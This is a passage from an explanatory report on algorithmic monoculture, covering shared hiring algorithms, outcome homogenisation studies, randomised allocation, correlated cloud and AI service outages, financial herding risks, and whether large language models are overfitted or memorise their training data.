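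For firms, the result is a stronger version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's. An applicant under polyculture needs only one score above the cutoff, so what counts is the most generous score that any firm gives. With a large number of firms, practically everyone gets a generous score from somebody, and the remaining differences reflect true value. The firms end up hiring almost exclusively the best applicants, although no firm can judge them well. A shared score contains the same error however many firms use it. (This depends on very large errors being rare. If they are common enough, a few wild overestimates decide who gets hired, and polyculture becomes a lottery.)

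Monoculture looks better for applicants than its critics assume. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, 500 will go without, however the firms rank them. Under monoculture, those who clear the cutoff get offers from every firm and can take their favourite, whereas under polyculture successful applicants often have to settle for whichever firm happened to overrate them. Applicants therefore get employers they like more, on average, under monoculture, as they did in Kim and colleagues' simulated labour market.

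But monoculture shifts some jobs from strong applicants to weaker ones whom the shared score overrates, which the average doesn't show. Strong applicants are almost certain to find a job under polyculture, while under monoculture one unlucky score can leave them without one. A strong applicant who fears unemployment more than a second-choice employer therefore has good reason to prefer polyculture. But polyculture also favours people with the means to apply widely, since each extra application is another chance of a generous score, whereas under monoculture extra applications gain them nothing. Peng and Garg note that American students who sent fifteen or more college applications through one common system were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

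All of this assumes that firms want the same people. If one firm needs careful workers and another needs bold ones, a single score discards information that both could use. Peng and Garg expect monoculture to do more harm in that case.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) challenges the most common objection to monoculture, that it shuts some people out everywhere. (Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model.) The paper argues from the fact that the number of jobs is fixed. Someone rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available and the runner-up is now at the top of the list. Polyculture also protects people less than it seems to. If each firm has a different favourite, someone whom every firm ranks second can still be left without a job.

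They make a similar argument about groups. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared algorithm leaves a whole group jobless only if it ranks all of them in the bottom ten. Under polyculture, with 90 different algorithms, a group can be left jobless in many ways, even if no algorithm ranks all its members at the bottom, so the risk is more than the small chance that all 90 do. If rankings are random, the risk is the same under both arrangements. Monoculture is worse if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, and polyculture is worse if none does.

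The argument is sound for jobs, because each person can hold only one, but not for interviews, because one applicant can get many. When all employers in Kim and colleagues' simulation shared one model, the same quarter of applicants got every interview.

The dispute is partly about how much an interview is worth to someone who doesn't get the job. Hedden and Raghavan think it is usually worth little. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose view they are answering, holds that an applicant has had a chance only if a person considers the application. A practical reason to side with Creel is that an employer can find out in an interview that a score was wrong, while an applicant who never gets one has no way to show the error.

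Hedden and Raghavan concede more to the argument that independent firms collectively have more information than one algorithm does. They respond that a single algorithm could combine the firms' different estimates. They simulated 1,000 candidates under three arrangements: one shared estimate of each candidate, a separate estimate for each firm, and a shared average of all the separate estimates. The shared average produced the best hires, the separate estimates came a close second, and the single estimate was further behind. One central system can therefore beat a varied market if it has all the information the firms have. They doubt that this is practical, since it could mean asking every hiring manager for an opinion on every candidate, which is the work the algorithm was meant to save.

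### Measuring whether the same people fail everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation and a way to measure it. They call it a systemic failure when every decision-maker fails the same person. Their measure divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the $k$ decision-makers failed people independently:

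$$H=\frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}\Pr(\text{decision-maker } i \text{ fails a person})}.$$

If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly reject 0.8% of applicants. If the actual figure is 4%, then $H = 4/0.8 = 5$. Dividing by the expected rate keeps inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous merely because they fail many people. It does not account for some people being harder to judge than others, a weakness shared by any null model based on accuracy alone.

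Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether systems that share components fail the same people. In one set of experiments, they used American census records to train simple models to predict several things about each person, such as employment, income and health insurance. Models trained on the same records had almost the same error rates as models each trained on a separate set of the same size, but they generally had more systemic failures. The effect faded as the sets grew, since two very large samples from one population contain much the same information. Homogenisation was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss people whom every model fails.

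Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had less consistent effects. On photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared foundation model failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what Bommasani and colleagues expected. They suggest that the models trained from scratch all picked up the quirks of one small set of photographs, while the foundation model had seen far more images. Training only a simple final layer on top of the foundation model gave more homogeneous results than adjusting the whole model. But in the language experiments, a method that left 99.92% of the shared parameters unchanged was no more homogenising than one that adjusted them all. How much two systems share therefore does not reliably predict how often they fail the same person.

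Toups and colleagues applied the measure to systems in commercial use, three for each of three tasks: recognising spoken commands, emotions in faces, and the sentiment of a text. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. Across the eleven datasets, the share of cases that all three systems got wrong was often about half the error rate of the best one. A customer who switched provider after a failure would therefore often have found that the new system failed on the same case.

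Competition did little to change this over the three years of data. When one company improved its system, on average only 10% of the improvement came on cases that both rivals were getting wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. On one dataset, Amazon's system for judging the sentiment of reviews cut its error rate by 2.5 percentage points in a year. It correctly judged 78 reviews that all three systems had previously got wrong, but began to fail on 78 others that both rivals also got wrong.

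People can also make the same mistakes as each other. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 photographs of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'. On the images that both dermatologists got right, the models failed together no more often than they would if their errors were independent, which suggests that some of the shared failures came from difficult images. But the models' joint failures also depended on skin colour. They were 8.2% more frequent than independent errors would produce for the darkest skin, and 1.5% less frequent for the lightest. The dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin colour. Replacing doctors with these models could therefore reduce shared mistakes overall while concentrating more of the remaining ones on patients with dark skin.

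### Four million applications through one vendor

Hiring is the main example in most of this literature, but until 2026 there was hardly any evidence from real hiring algorithms used by several employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that sells screening tools. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

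Applicants to these employers play twelve or sixteen short online games, which are supposed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average it recommends 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

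One vendor controls all the models in this study, but the models differ because employers supply different examples of good staff. Only 42 models served more than one company, and few people applied to two companies that used the same model. The study is therefore mostly about centralised supply of similar models, and provides little evidence about what happens when everyone uses the same model.

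American regulators use a rule of thumb under which a hiring process has adverse impact if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Pymetrics passed when its results were averaged over all positions. It recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, and the company's own researchers had earlier reported similar results. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues tested each position separately, as they argue the rule requires, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people.

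Averaging can hide such differences because a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs offsets one that rejects it for jobs in finance. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination is easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm. Outsiders could detect it in the pymetrics records, but only after they obtained them and looked at the right level of detail. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so the true number of affected positions may well be higher. Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation but does not by itself make a hiring process illegal. It also isn't evidence of monoculture, since 156 separate vendors could have produced the same bias.

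The second finding is that applicants failed to get any recommendation more often than they would have if each position had decided independently, however many positions they applied to. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation from pymetrics. The figure would have been about 3% if each position had independently turned down the average 41.8% of its applicants. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. That figure is much less certain, because 84% of applicants applied only once and just 522 applied exactly ten times, so 4% is about 21 people.

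The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through its other models, to see what would have happened if they had applied elsewhere. The results covered 939 people and 495 models, and every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 models. The researchers then simulated people applying to more positions than they really had, using only positions that shared some applicants with the ones they chose. On average, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models had been independent. The least successful applicants would need far more. If ten models were picked at random, the applicant with only 52 recommendations would have about a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all of them. With 25 models, the chance would be 6%.

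### How much of this is due to the shared vendor?

Some applicants are more likely to be rejected than others, and this alone makes rejections cluster, just as hard questions make unrelated models fail together. If half of all applicants face a 20% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half face 60%, four independent employers will all reject 6.6% of people. The measure predicts only 2.6%, based on the average rejection rate of 40%. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues have no outside measure of how good the applicants were, or of how well the games predict performance, so they can't say how much of the excess comes from differences between applicants.

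For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues analysed the replies to about 83,000 invented applications sent to 108 large American companies in an earlier study led by the economist Patrick Kline. Those companies used a mixture of human and algorithmic screening. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found that the rate at which applicants failed everywhere was close to what would be expected if each company had decided independently. They conclude that the clustering in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of centralised assessment.

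The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the invented applicants were designed to be alike. The researchers treated two applications as coming from one person if they matched on name, race, gender, age group and a few other details that Kline's team had varied on purpose. Kline's team chose the other details to make the applications equally appealing. If applicants barely differ in anything employers care about, their rejections will look independent even when all the employers have the same preferences. The companies in that study were also filling only entry-level jobs, while the pymetrics positions went up to director. A better test would follow the same real applicants through several vendors' tools.

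Part of the clustering probably does come from the vendor reusing game results, which is a simpler cause than similar models. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's results for 330 days and uses them for any further application in that time. Someone who plays badly because of a headache or a poor connection therefore takes that result to every pymetrics employer they apply to for most of a year. Letting people replay the games might correct the error, but varying the models would not, because they would all still rely on the same results.

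The study counts "do not recommend" as a rejection, on the grounds that a position receives 2,404 applications on average and nobody can read them all. That is plausible, but the researchers did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired, and some employers received finer grades than yes or no. Recommended applicants also still had to get through the rest of the hiring process. So the study can show that one vendor's tools repeatedly turned the same people away, but not how many of them stayed unemployed as a result.

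In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), an interview with three of the researchers, Sarah Bana says that the paper contains no causal evidence. The data also end in 2022, before employers could screen applicants with today's language models, and scoring applicants on games may give quite different results from having a model read their résumés. Still, the data cover real decisions about millions of people, and they show that this vendor's models did not reject people independently and that nobody in the sample failed every model.

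### Choosing partly at random

If employers using the same ranking all reject the same people, a simple remedy is to make some of the choices by lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* for jobs, medical treatment and other goods that cannot go to everyone who deserves them. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness, in which people with a stronger claim to a good should have a better chance of getting it, but someone with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance.

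Their basic scheme is a weighted lottery. If applicant $i$ has a claim of strength $c_i$, the chance of winning the first place is

$$\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j},$$

and the organiser repeats the draw among those who remain until all the places are gone. Three applicants with claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 would have chances of 45%, 30% and 25%. If several employers use the same scores but hold separate draws, the same person no longer has to lose every time, even if one vendor runs all the draws.

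Jain and colleagues' second argument, which doesn't depend on Broome, is that a fixed cutoff treats uncertain scores as exact. In one widely used census dataset, 95% of people have recorded characteristics that appear in both the high-income and low-income classes, so no model could reliably separate them using those characteristics. When two applicants' scores differ by less than the likely error, choosing between them at random loses little accuracy and avoids repeating the same arbitrary decision at every employer.

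Random choices also produce information. An employer that interviews only people with high scores never learns how the others would have done. Hedden and Raghavan modelled a similar problem, in which people repeatedly choose between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If everyone shares a single record, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. They proved that over a long enough period, groups with separate records are more likely to identify the better option. Bana advises employers to regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. At an average pymetrics position, about 1,000 applicants get no recommendation, so letting 5% of them through would add about 50 applications to consider.

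A full lottery lowers the average claim of those chosen by much more. In the example with three applicants, always choosing the strongest selects someone with a claim of 0.9, while the lottery averages 0.71. The loss grows with the number of weak applicants. If one person has a claim of 0.9 and 99 others have claims of 0.1, the strongest applicant has only an 8.3% chance of being chosen. Such a low chance is hard to defend when the job is surgery, or when the score is known to be accurate. Employers could limit the loss by drawing lots only among applicants close to the cutoff, but this would not help anyone whom the shared algorithm badly underrates.

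Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that fairness calls for a lottery when claims are unequal. Broome finds it implausible that someone with a slightly weaker claim should get no chance at all. They reply that he gives no argument for this, and that perhaps the good should go to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, a lottery can be further from the fair distribution than a fixed choice. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first person the job outright is closer to those odds than tossing a coin.

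An employer that selects applicants by lot accepts somewhat weaker hires, while much of the benefit goes to applicants and other employers, so few employers are likely to do it unless a regulator or a common vendor makes them. Where the number of jobs is fixed, each person hired by lot also takes the place of someone with a higher score.

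## How one fault reaches many users at once

A shared hiring algorithm can exclude people while working as its maker intended. A shared component can also be brittle in the engineering sense, meaning that it can break and affect everyone who relies on it at the same time.

### The arithmetic of shared failure

If a hundred firms each have a 1% chance of an outage on any given day, an average of one firm is out each day, whether every firm runs its own system or all of them rely on one supplier. If the systems are separate and fail independently, no firm is out on 37% of days, and five or more are out about one day in 290. The chance that all hundred fail together is $0.01^{100}$, or $10^{-200}$, which is effectively zero. If they share a supplier whose outages stop them all, no firm is out on 99% of days, and all hundred are out on the other 1%.

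When losses simply add up, the two arrangements cost the same. If an assistant that drafts emails goes down for an hour, each user loses about as much as if it had failed for that user alone. But a hospital whose computers fail can send patients to another hospital only if the other one's computers still work. To see how much this could matter, suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of firms that are out, $N$. With separate systems, the average daily harm is

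$$E[N^2]=\text{Var}(N)+E[N]^2=0.99+1=1.99.$$

With a shared supplier it is $0.01\times100^2=100$, about fifty times as much.

A large supplier may well be more reliable than a firm's own system. If it failed on only 0.2% of days, each firm would have a fifth as many outages and would be right to switch. Yet the average harm would be 20, ten times the figure for separate systems. Under this assumption, the shared supplier would have to fail less than about once every fourteen years to do less harm overall. Each firm considers its own risk of an outage, but much of the extra harm from failing together falls on others.

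A firm can protect itself by keeping a second supplier in reserve. If the two fail independently and the firm can switch at once, it will lose service on one day in 10,000. The second supplier must also have enough capacity for all the customers who switch to it when the first one fails.

### The software monoculture debate

Long before large language models, computer security specialists argued about how one fault could reach many users. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance of desktop software put computing in general at risk. They wanted "to break the monoculture" (quoted in Ward, 2003, *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*).

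Daniel Geer distinguished two dangers in *Monoculture*, a published exchange with Dave Aucsmith (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003). One is an attack on something unique and essential, such as an airport's radar, which its owner can protect with layers of defence and spare equipment. The other is a cascade, in which each computer an attacker takes over goes on to attack others. Cascades spread most easily when all the machines are alike, because they share the same security holes. Spare machines of the same kind don't protect against a cascade, since the attack works on them too.

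Aucsmith replied that diversity is expensive. Organisations standardise their computers to save on buying, running and maintaining them, just as an airline flies few types of aircraft even though a design defect might ground the whole fleet. Uniformity can also help security, because a company with one kind of system has only one set of patches to test and install. The airline comparison suits a single buyer better than a whole country, though, because passengers can switch airlines if one fleet is grounded, but not if every airline flies the same aircraft.

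A single company can also make copies of its own product differ. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* reports that in 2006 Microsoft announced code-scrambling for Windows Vista, to make it harder for one attack to work on every copy. Geer saw this as vindication. The same concern applies to AI because an input that misleads one model often misleads others, including models from different developers.

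The clearest case of a shared software fault was an accident. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software, and the computers crashed and kept restarting. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was live for only 78 minutes. According to SecurityWeek, one part of the software received inputs that did not match those another part had checked, and then tried to read memory outside its proper range. CrowdStrike had no test that would have caught the problem.

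Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices, yet TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* describes major disruption at hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of the company's Windows installations were back online ten days later.

This only partly fits the 2003 argument. More than 99% of Windows machines kept working, so the operating system alone was not the cause. The fault was in a much less common product, whose customers included organisations that many other people depend on. Market share is therefore a poor guide to how much damage a shared fault can do. But a mixture of operating systems did help, since CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* confirms that Linux and macOS computers did not use the faulty file and were unaffected.

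### Outages in the services beneath AI

AI products also share infrastructure outside their models. They run in rented data centres and reach users through other companies' networks, so a fault in either can stop several products at once.

On 19 and 20 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a failure in its Northern Virginia region that lasted fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find this database through an address record. For resilience, AWS runs three independent copies of the program that automatically updates the record. One copy fell far behind and wrote an old set of addresses over a newer set that another copy had just installed. The second copy, which was clearing out old sets at the time, then deleted this one and left the record empty. Engineers had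 to repair the record because the automatic system could not.

The engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but other systems had failed in the meantime. The program that manages AWS's physical servers uses the database to check in with each of them regularly. When the database came back, the program tried to renew contact with so many servers that its attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later, an automatic health check began to remove working equipment from service because some new servers had joined before their network connections were ready. Customers could not reliably start new servers until more than eleven hours after AWS fixed the original fault.

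ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected, and Heise's *AWS Outage* adds the messaging service Signal. Servers that were already running kept working, and customers with copies of their database in other regions could use those, although the copies fell out of sync with the original. But the regions were not fully independent. Customers of one AWS data-analysis service who used a certain type of login could not run queries anywhere in the world for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the service check those logins in Northern Virginia.

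A month later, a failure at Cloudflare interrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and, reportedly, Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) says that Cloudflare's network serves about 20% of the world's websites. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file listing the features that a machine-learning model uses to tell people from bots. The file normally lists about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. When the file exceeded that limit, the software crashed on machines throughout the network. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was working after nearly six.

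Cloudflare was replacing an older version of its traffic software at the time. The new version returned error pages, while the old one kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites on the old version that used the scores to block bots therefore blocked real people too. Those that ignored the scores had no trouble, so even the differences between two versions of one company's program limited the damage.

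Cloudflare sends the file to its whole network every few minutes because attackers change their tactics quickly. Sending it to a few machines first would limit the harm from a bad file but would leave the other machines without the latest defences for longer.

### When the backup fails too

A company that pays for several AI models may still find that none of them is working. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, all had outages within a few hours. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on* reports that Anthropic confirmed errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time. They ended at 9:16, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI's trouble began at about 7:43 with a routing error, which it fixed in 34 minutes, but more errors followed. Grok was out for three hours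 and 37 minutes, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

Two of the three outages are plausibly linked. SpaceXAI blamed a failure at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to "compute partners" it did not name (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic rents Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, for a reported $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Anthropic attributed its outage to an infrastructure problem but did not say where. None of the companies had connected the incidents when eWeek reported on them.

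A rough calculation makes a partial link more likely than pure chance. If each company had one three-hour incident a week, at random times, all three would overlap about once in twenty years. If the Memphis failure explains the trouble at both Anthropic and SpaceXAI, only OpenAI's has to be a coincidence, and the chance of that would be about 4%. (Incidents probably cluster in busy hours, which would make overlaps of either kind more common.)

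A Claude customer with an OpenAI account would probably have found ChatGPT working for the first 80 minutes. A customer with Grok as a backup would have fared worse. Contracts with several developers therefore don't guarantee a company independent AI supplies, because the developers may rent computing capacity from the same provider.

Switching to a different model from the same company can help even less. On 23 November 2026, errors affected Anthropic's models from Haiku 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 at the same time, along with the website and coding tool people use to access them. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) reports that the incident lasted an hour and 18 minutes.

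These outages are evidence about centralised deployment and the infrastructure beneath it. Going by the companies' explanations, none of them happened because different models had learned the same thing. They were easy to notice because the services stopped or returned errors. A widely used model that kept running but gave everyone the same bad advice could do harm for much longer before anybody realised.

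### What financial regulators fear

People have worried about that second kind of failure most in finance. Suppose a hundred investment funds each have an even chance of selling a share after ambiguous news. If they decide independently, between 40 and 60 of them will sell about 96% of the time. If they all follow one model's advice, either none or all of them will sell, and if all sell, the price could fall much further than the news justifies.

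*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2023 warning by Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that AI could promote herding if traders got "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator". His mention of a data aggregator covers funds that use different models but buy the same faulty data.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, lists market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among the ways AI could make finance less stable. In early 2025 it asked its members how they monitor these risks, and received 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Its report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), says that many authorities ask firms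 about AI from outside suppliers, but only a limited number look for signs that AI is making markets move together. Only a few ask firms how serious they think the risk of herding is. Most of the reporting is voluntary and irregular, and authorities disagree on what counts as AI.

The risk also seemed limited at that time because financial firms apparently made little use of generative AI for critical functions. Slides by Oezcan (2025), a member of the Board's secretariat, describe the growth in adoption as "not yet transformational". Fears about AI herding in finance therefore mostly concern a future in which firms rely more on AI. But so few authorities watch for correlated trading that the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that it isn't happening.

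The Board saw developments in the supply of AI that could raise or lower the risk. Cheaper open-weight models and new suppliers give firms more choice, but some technology companies now provide both the models and the computing infrastructure. A bank could buy fraud detection, customer service and document search from three vendors and find that all three run on the same model in the same company's data centres.

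### Acting differently when it pays to

Human traders herd as well, often by copying one another. AI traders might follow the crowd less and still make the same trades, because copies of one model can reach the same decision without watching anyone. Predicting how they would behave in a market requires knowing how similar their choices are to begin with and whether they can choose differently from one another when that would be more profitable.

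Ballestero and colleagues tested both with a game. They asked 16 language models and 301 people in the United States twelve open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. In one version, any valid answer would do. In another, players succeeded only if they gave the same answer as an unseen partner, and in a third, only if they gave a different one. The researchers asked each model each question 50 times in every version and measured how often two independent answers matched. The table's figures for models compare two copies of the same model.

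| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% |
| Reward for matching | 31% | 72% |
| Reward for differing | 4% | 27% |

The models responded to the incentives, as people did, but were much better at matching answers than at giving different ones. Choosing at random would have made their answers differ more often. Even when naming a month, which has only twelve valid answers, two players choosing at random would match just 8% of the time.

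Individual models varied widely around the average. When the goal was to differ, two copies of DeepSeek-R1 matched 11% of the time, while two copies of Google's Gemma 3 matched 93% of the time, about as often as they did when the goal was to match. All the models came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

In their written reasoning, the models often concluded that they should choose something obscure, but two copies that reason in the same way can still settle on the same obscure city. Their answers matched less often when the researchers told them to write a long list of answers first and then pick one at random. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced matches. Pairing different models helped too, but across all pairs of models, answers still matched 36% of the time when there was no reward for matching or differing, compared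 with 14% for people. Adding randomness also makes a model's copies worse at coordinating when they need to.

The paper also calculates how much similarity lowers the quality of hires, building on Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. If two firms' AI agents screen applicants from different but equally informative documents, one using CVs and the other covering letters, 73% of the people each firm hires are highly productive. If both agents use the same documents, 69% are.

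Herding could be milder or worse in a market than in these games, because traders see prices. When many of them sell, the falling price may tempt others to buy or frighten more into selling. The players in the experiment answered once and did not learn what others had done, so their results show a tendency to act alike but not how far prices would move.

Ballestero and colleagues cite mixed evidence from settings closer to real trade. Cao and colleagues (2026) present field evidence that access to generative AI led to monoculture in the cryptocurrency market. In bargaining experiments, however, Imas and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that dealings conducted through AI were more alike than those between people. Buyers and sellers want opposite things, so identical models acting for them may still behave differently. Funds that hold the same shares and read the same news have less reason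 to act differently.

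## Whether large, centrally trained models are overfitted

How far a model's faults spread depends on how many people share it. Rao blames overfitting for the faults themselves, as do Siddarth and colleagues, though they mean different things by it. The term can describe a model that fits its training text so closely that it does worse on new text, or one that does better on the public tests developers use to compare models than on real work. It can also describe a model that learns, during preference tuning, to give answers that score well with the model that imitates human raters but that people like less. Whether centralisation is to blame depends partly on whether a small developer would have the same problems.

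### Why a very large model can fit its data exactly and still work

Training error is a model's error on the examples it was trained on, and test error is its error on new examples. As a model gets more parameters, its training error falls, while its test error often falls, rises as the model begins to fit the noise in its data, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent, and textbooks long taught only the first fall and the rise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to about three decades before it became well known, and points out that it also occurs in linear models and random forests.

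The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein illustrates it with ten data points. A model with 4 parameters can't pass through all ten, so it fits a smooth curve near them. A model with 10 parameters can just pass through all ten, but only by swinging wildly between them. A model with 10,000 parameters passes through all ten and stays smooth in between.

A smaller example shows what causes the swings. Suppose a model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results, and the correct weights are 1 and 0. It learns from two examples, with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). The correct output is 1 for both, but someone recorded the second as 1.1. The only weights that fit both records exactly are −9 and 10, so for the new input (1, 0) the model gives −9 instead of 1.

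With a third input, which is 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, infinitely many sets of weights fit the records. Ordinary training that starts from zero settles on the smallest set, about 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The third weight fits most of the recording error. For the same new case, with a third input of 0, the model gives 0.5, so it is wrong by 0.5 instead of 10.

A model that fits its training data perfectly can do well or badly on new data. *Fitting Elephants* (2021) gives the example of a model that returns the right value for every training example and zero for everything else. But *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) notes that the model with the lowest test error can be one that fits noisy training data perfectly. Neither a huge number of parameters nor a training error of zero therefore shows that a model is overfitted.

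### How much language models memorise

Most large language models are in a different position, because they train on far more text than they could store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much they can hold. They count only what a model knows about a particular text beyond what general knowledge would predict:

$$\text{memorised bits}=\log_2\frac{\max\{p(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

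Here $p(x)$ is the probability the trained model gives to text $x$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability from a reference model representing general knowledge. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 50, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of it. A model that gives the value of $2^{100}$ by doing the arithmetic has memorised nothing under this definition.

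Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. As the datasets grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits for another family of small models, so the figure depends on the set-up.) On real text, models memorised until they reached capacity, which was also when double descent began. With more data, they stored less about particular passages and relied more on general patterns.

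Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 0.002 bits per token. If its perplexity is 8, it would need an average of three bits per token to reproduce the text exactly, so it could store less than a thousandth of the information required. A model with a trillion parameters could store about 8%. Both figures extrapolate from much smaller models, but capacity per parameter would have to be more than ten times higher for even the larger model to memorise all the text.

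Memorisation is far above average in some cases. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely, and the researchers got it to produce a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter book from the first few words.

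Larger models memorise more of their training data. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) gave 20 open models 32 tokens from their training data and checked whether they reproduced the next 32. The memorisation rate rose with size within each model family but differed up to a hundredfold between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, had the highest rate at nearly 10%. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 models of the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports near-verbatim memorisation of code in 0.3% to 1.0% of samples, with rates up to 50% lower in a smaller model trained on the same data.

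Rao is therefore right that large models pick up more of the accidental details of their training text. But this is overfitting only if it makes them worse on new text, which these measurements don't show. Rao also cites the entrepreneur Emmett Shear's remark that the leading models are massively overfitted because developers barely regularise them, meaning that developers do little during training to discourage the models from fitting the data too closely. A model trained on far more data than it can store needs less regularisation.

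That could change as data becomes scarce. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing power used for pre-training, the first phase of training, grows fourfold. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about 1,000 times as much computing power. In the paper's experiments with only 200 million tokens, the usual amount of weight decay (a form of regularisation that pulls parameters towards zero) did not prevent overfitting. The best amount was 30 times larger for the models with the most parameters relative to their data. Rao's worry may therefore become more realistic, but stronger weight decay is a partial remedy.

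Concentrating data with a few developers makes this kind of overfitting less likely. A hospital that trains a large model only on its own records will run short of data much sooner than a developer with records from a hundred hospitals.

### Proofs that no training text contained

A model that could only repeat its training data could not help anyone prove a new theorem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes another computer-checked AI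 proof, which OpenAI released in October. It proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate computation. Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that problem for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction.

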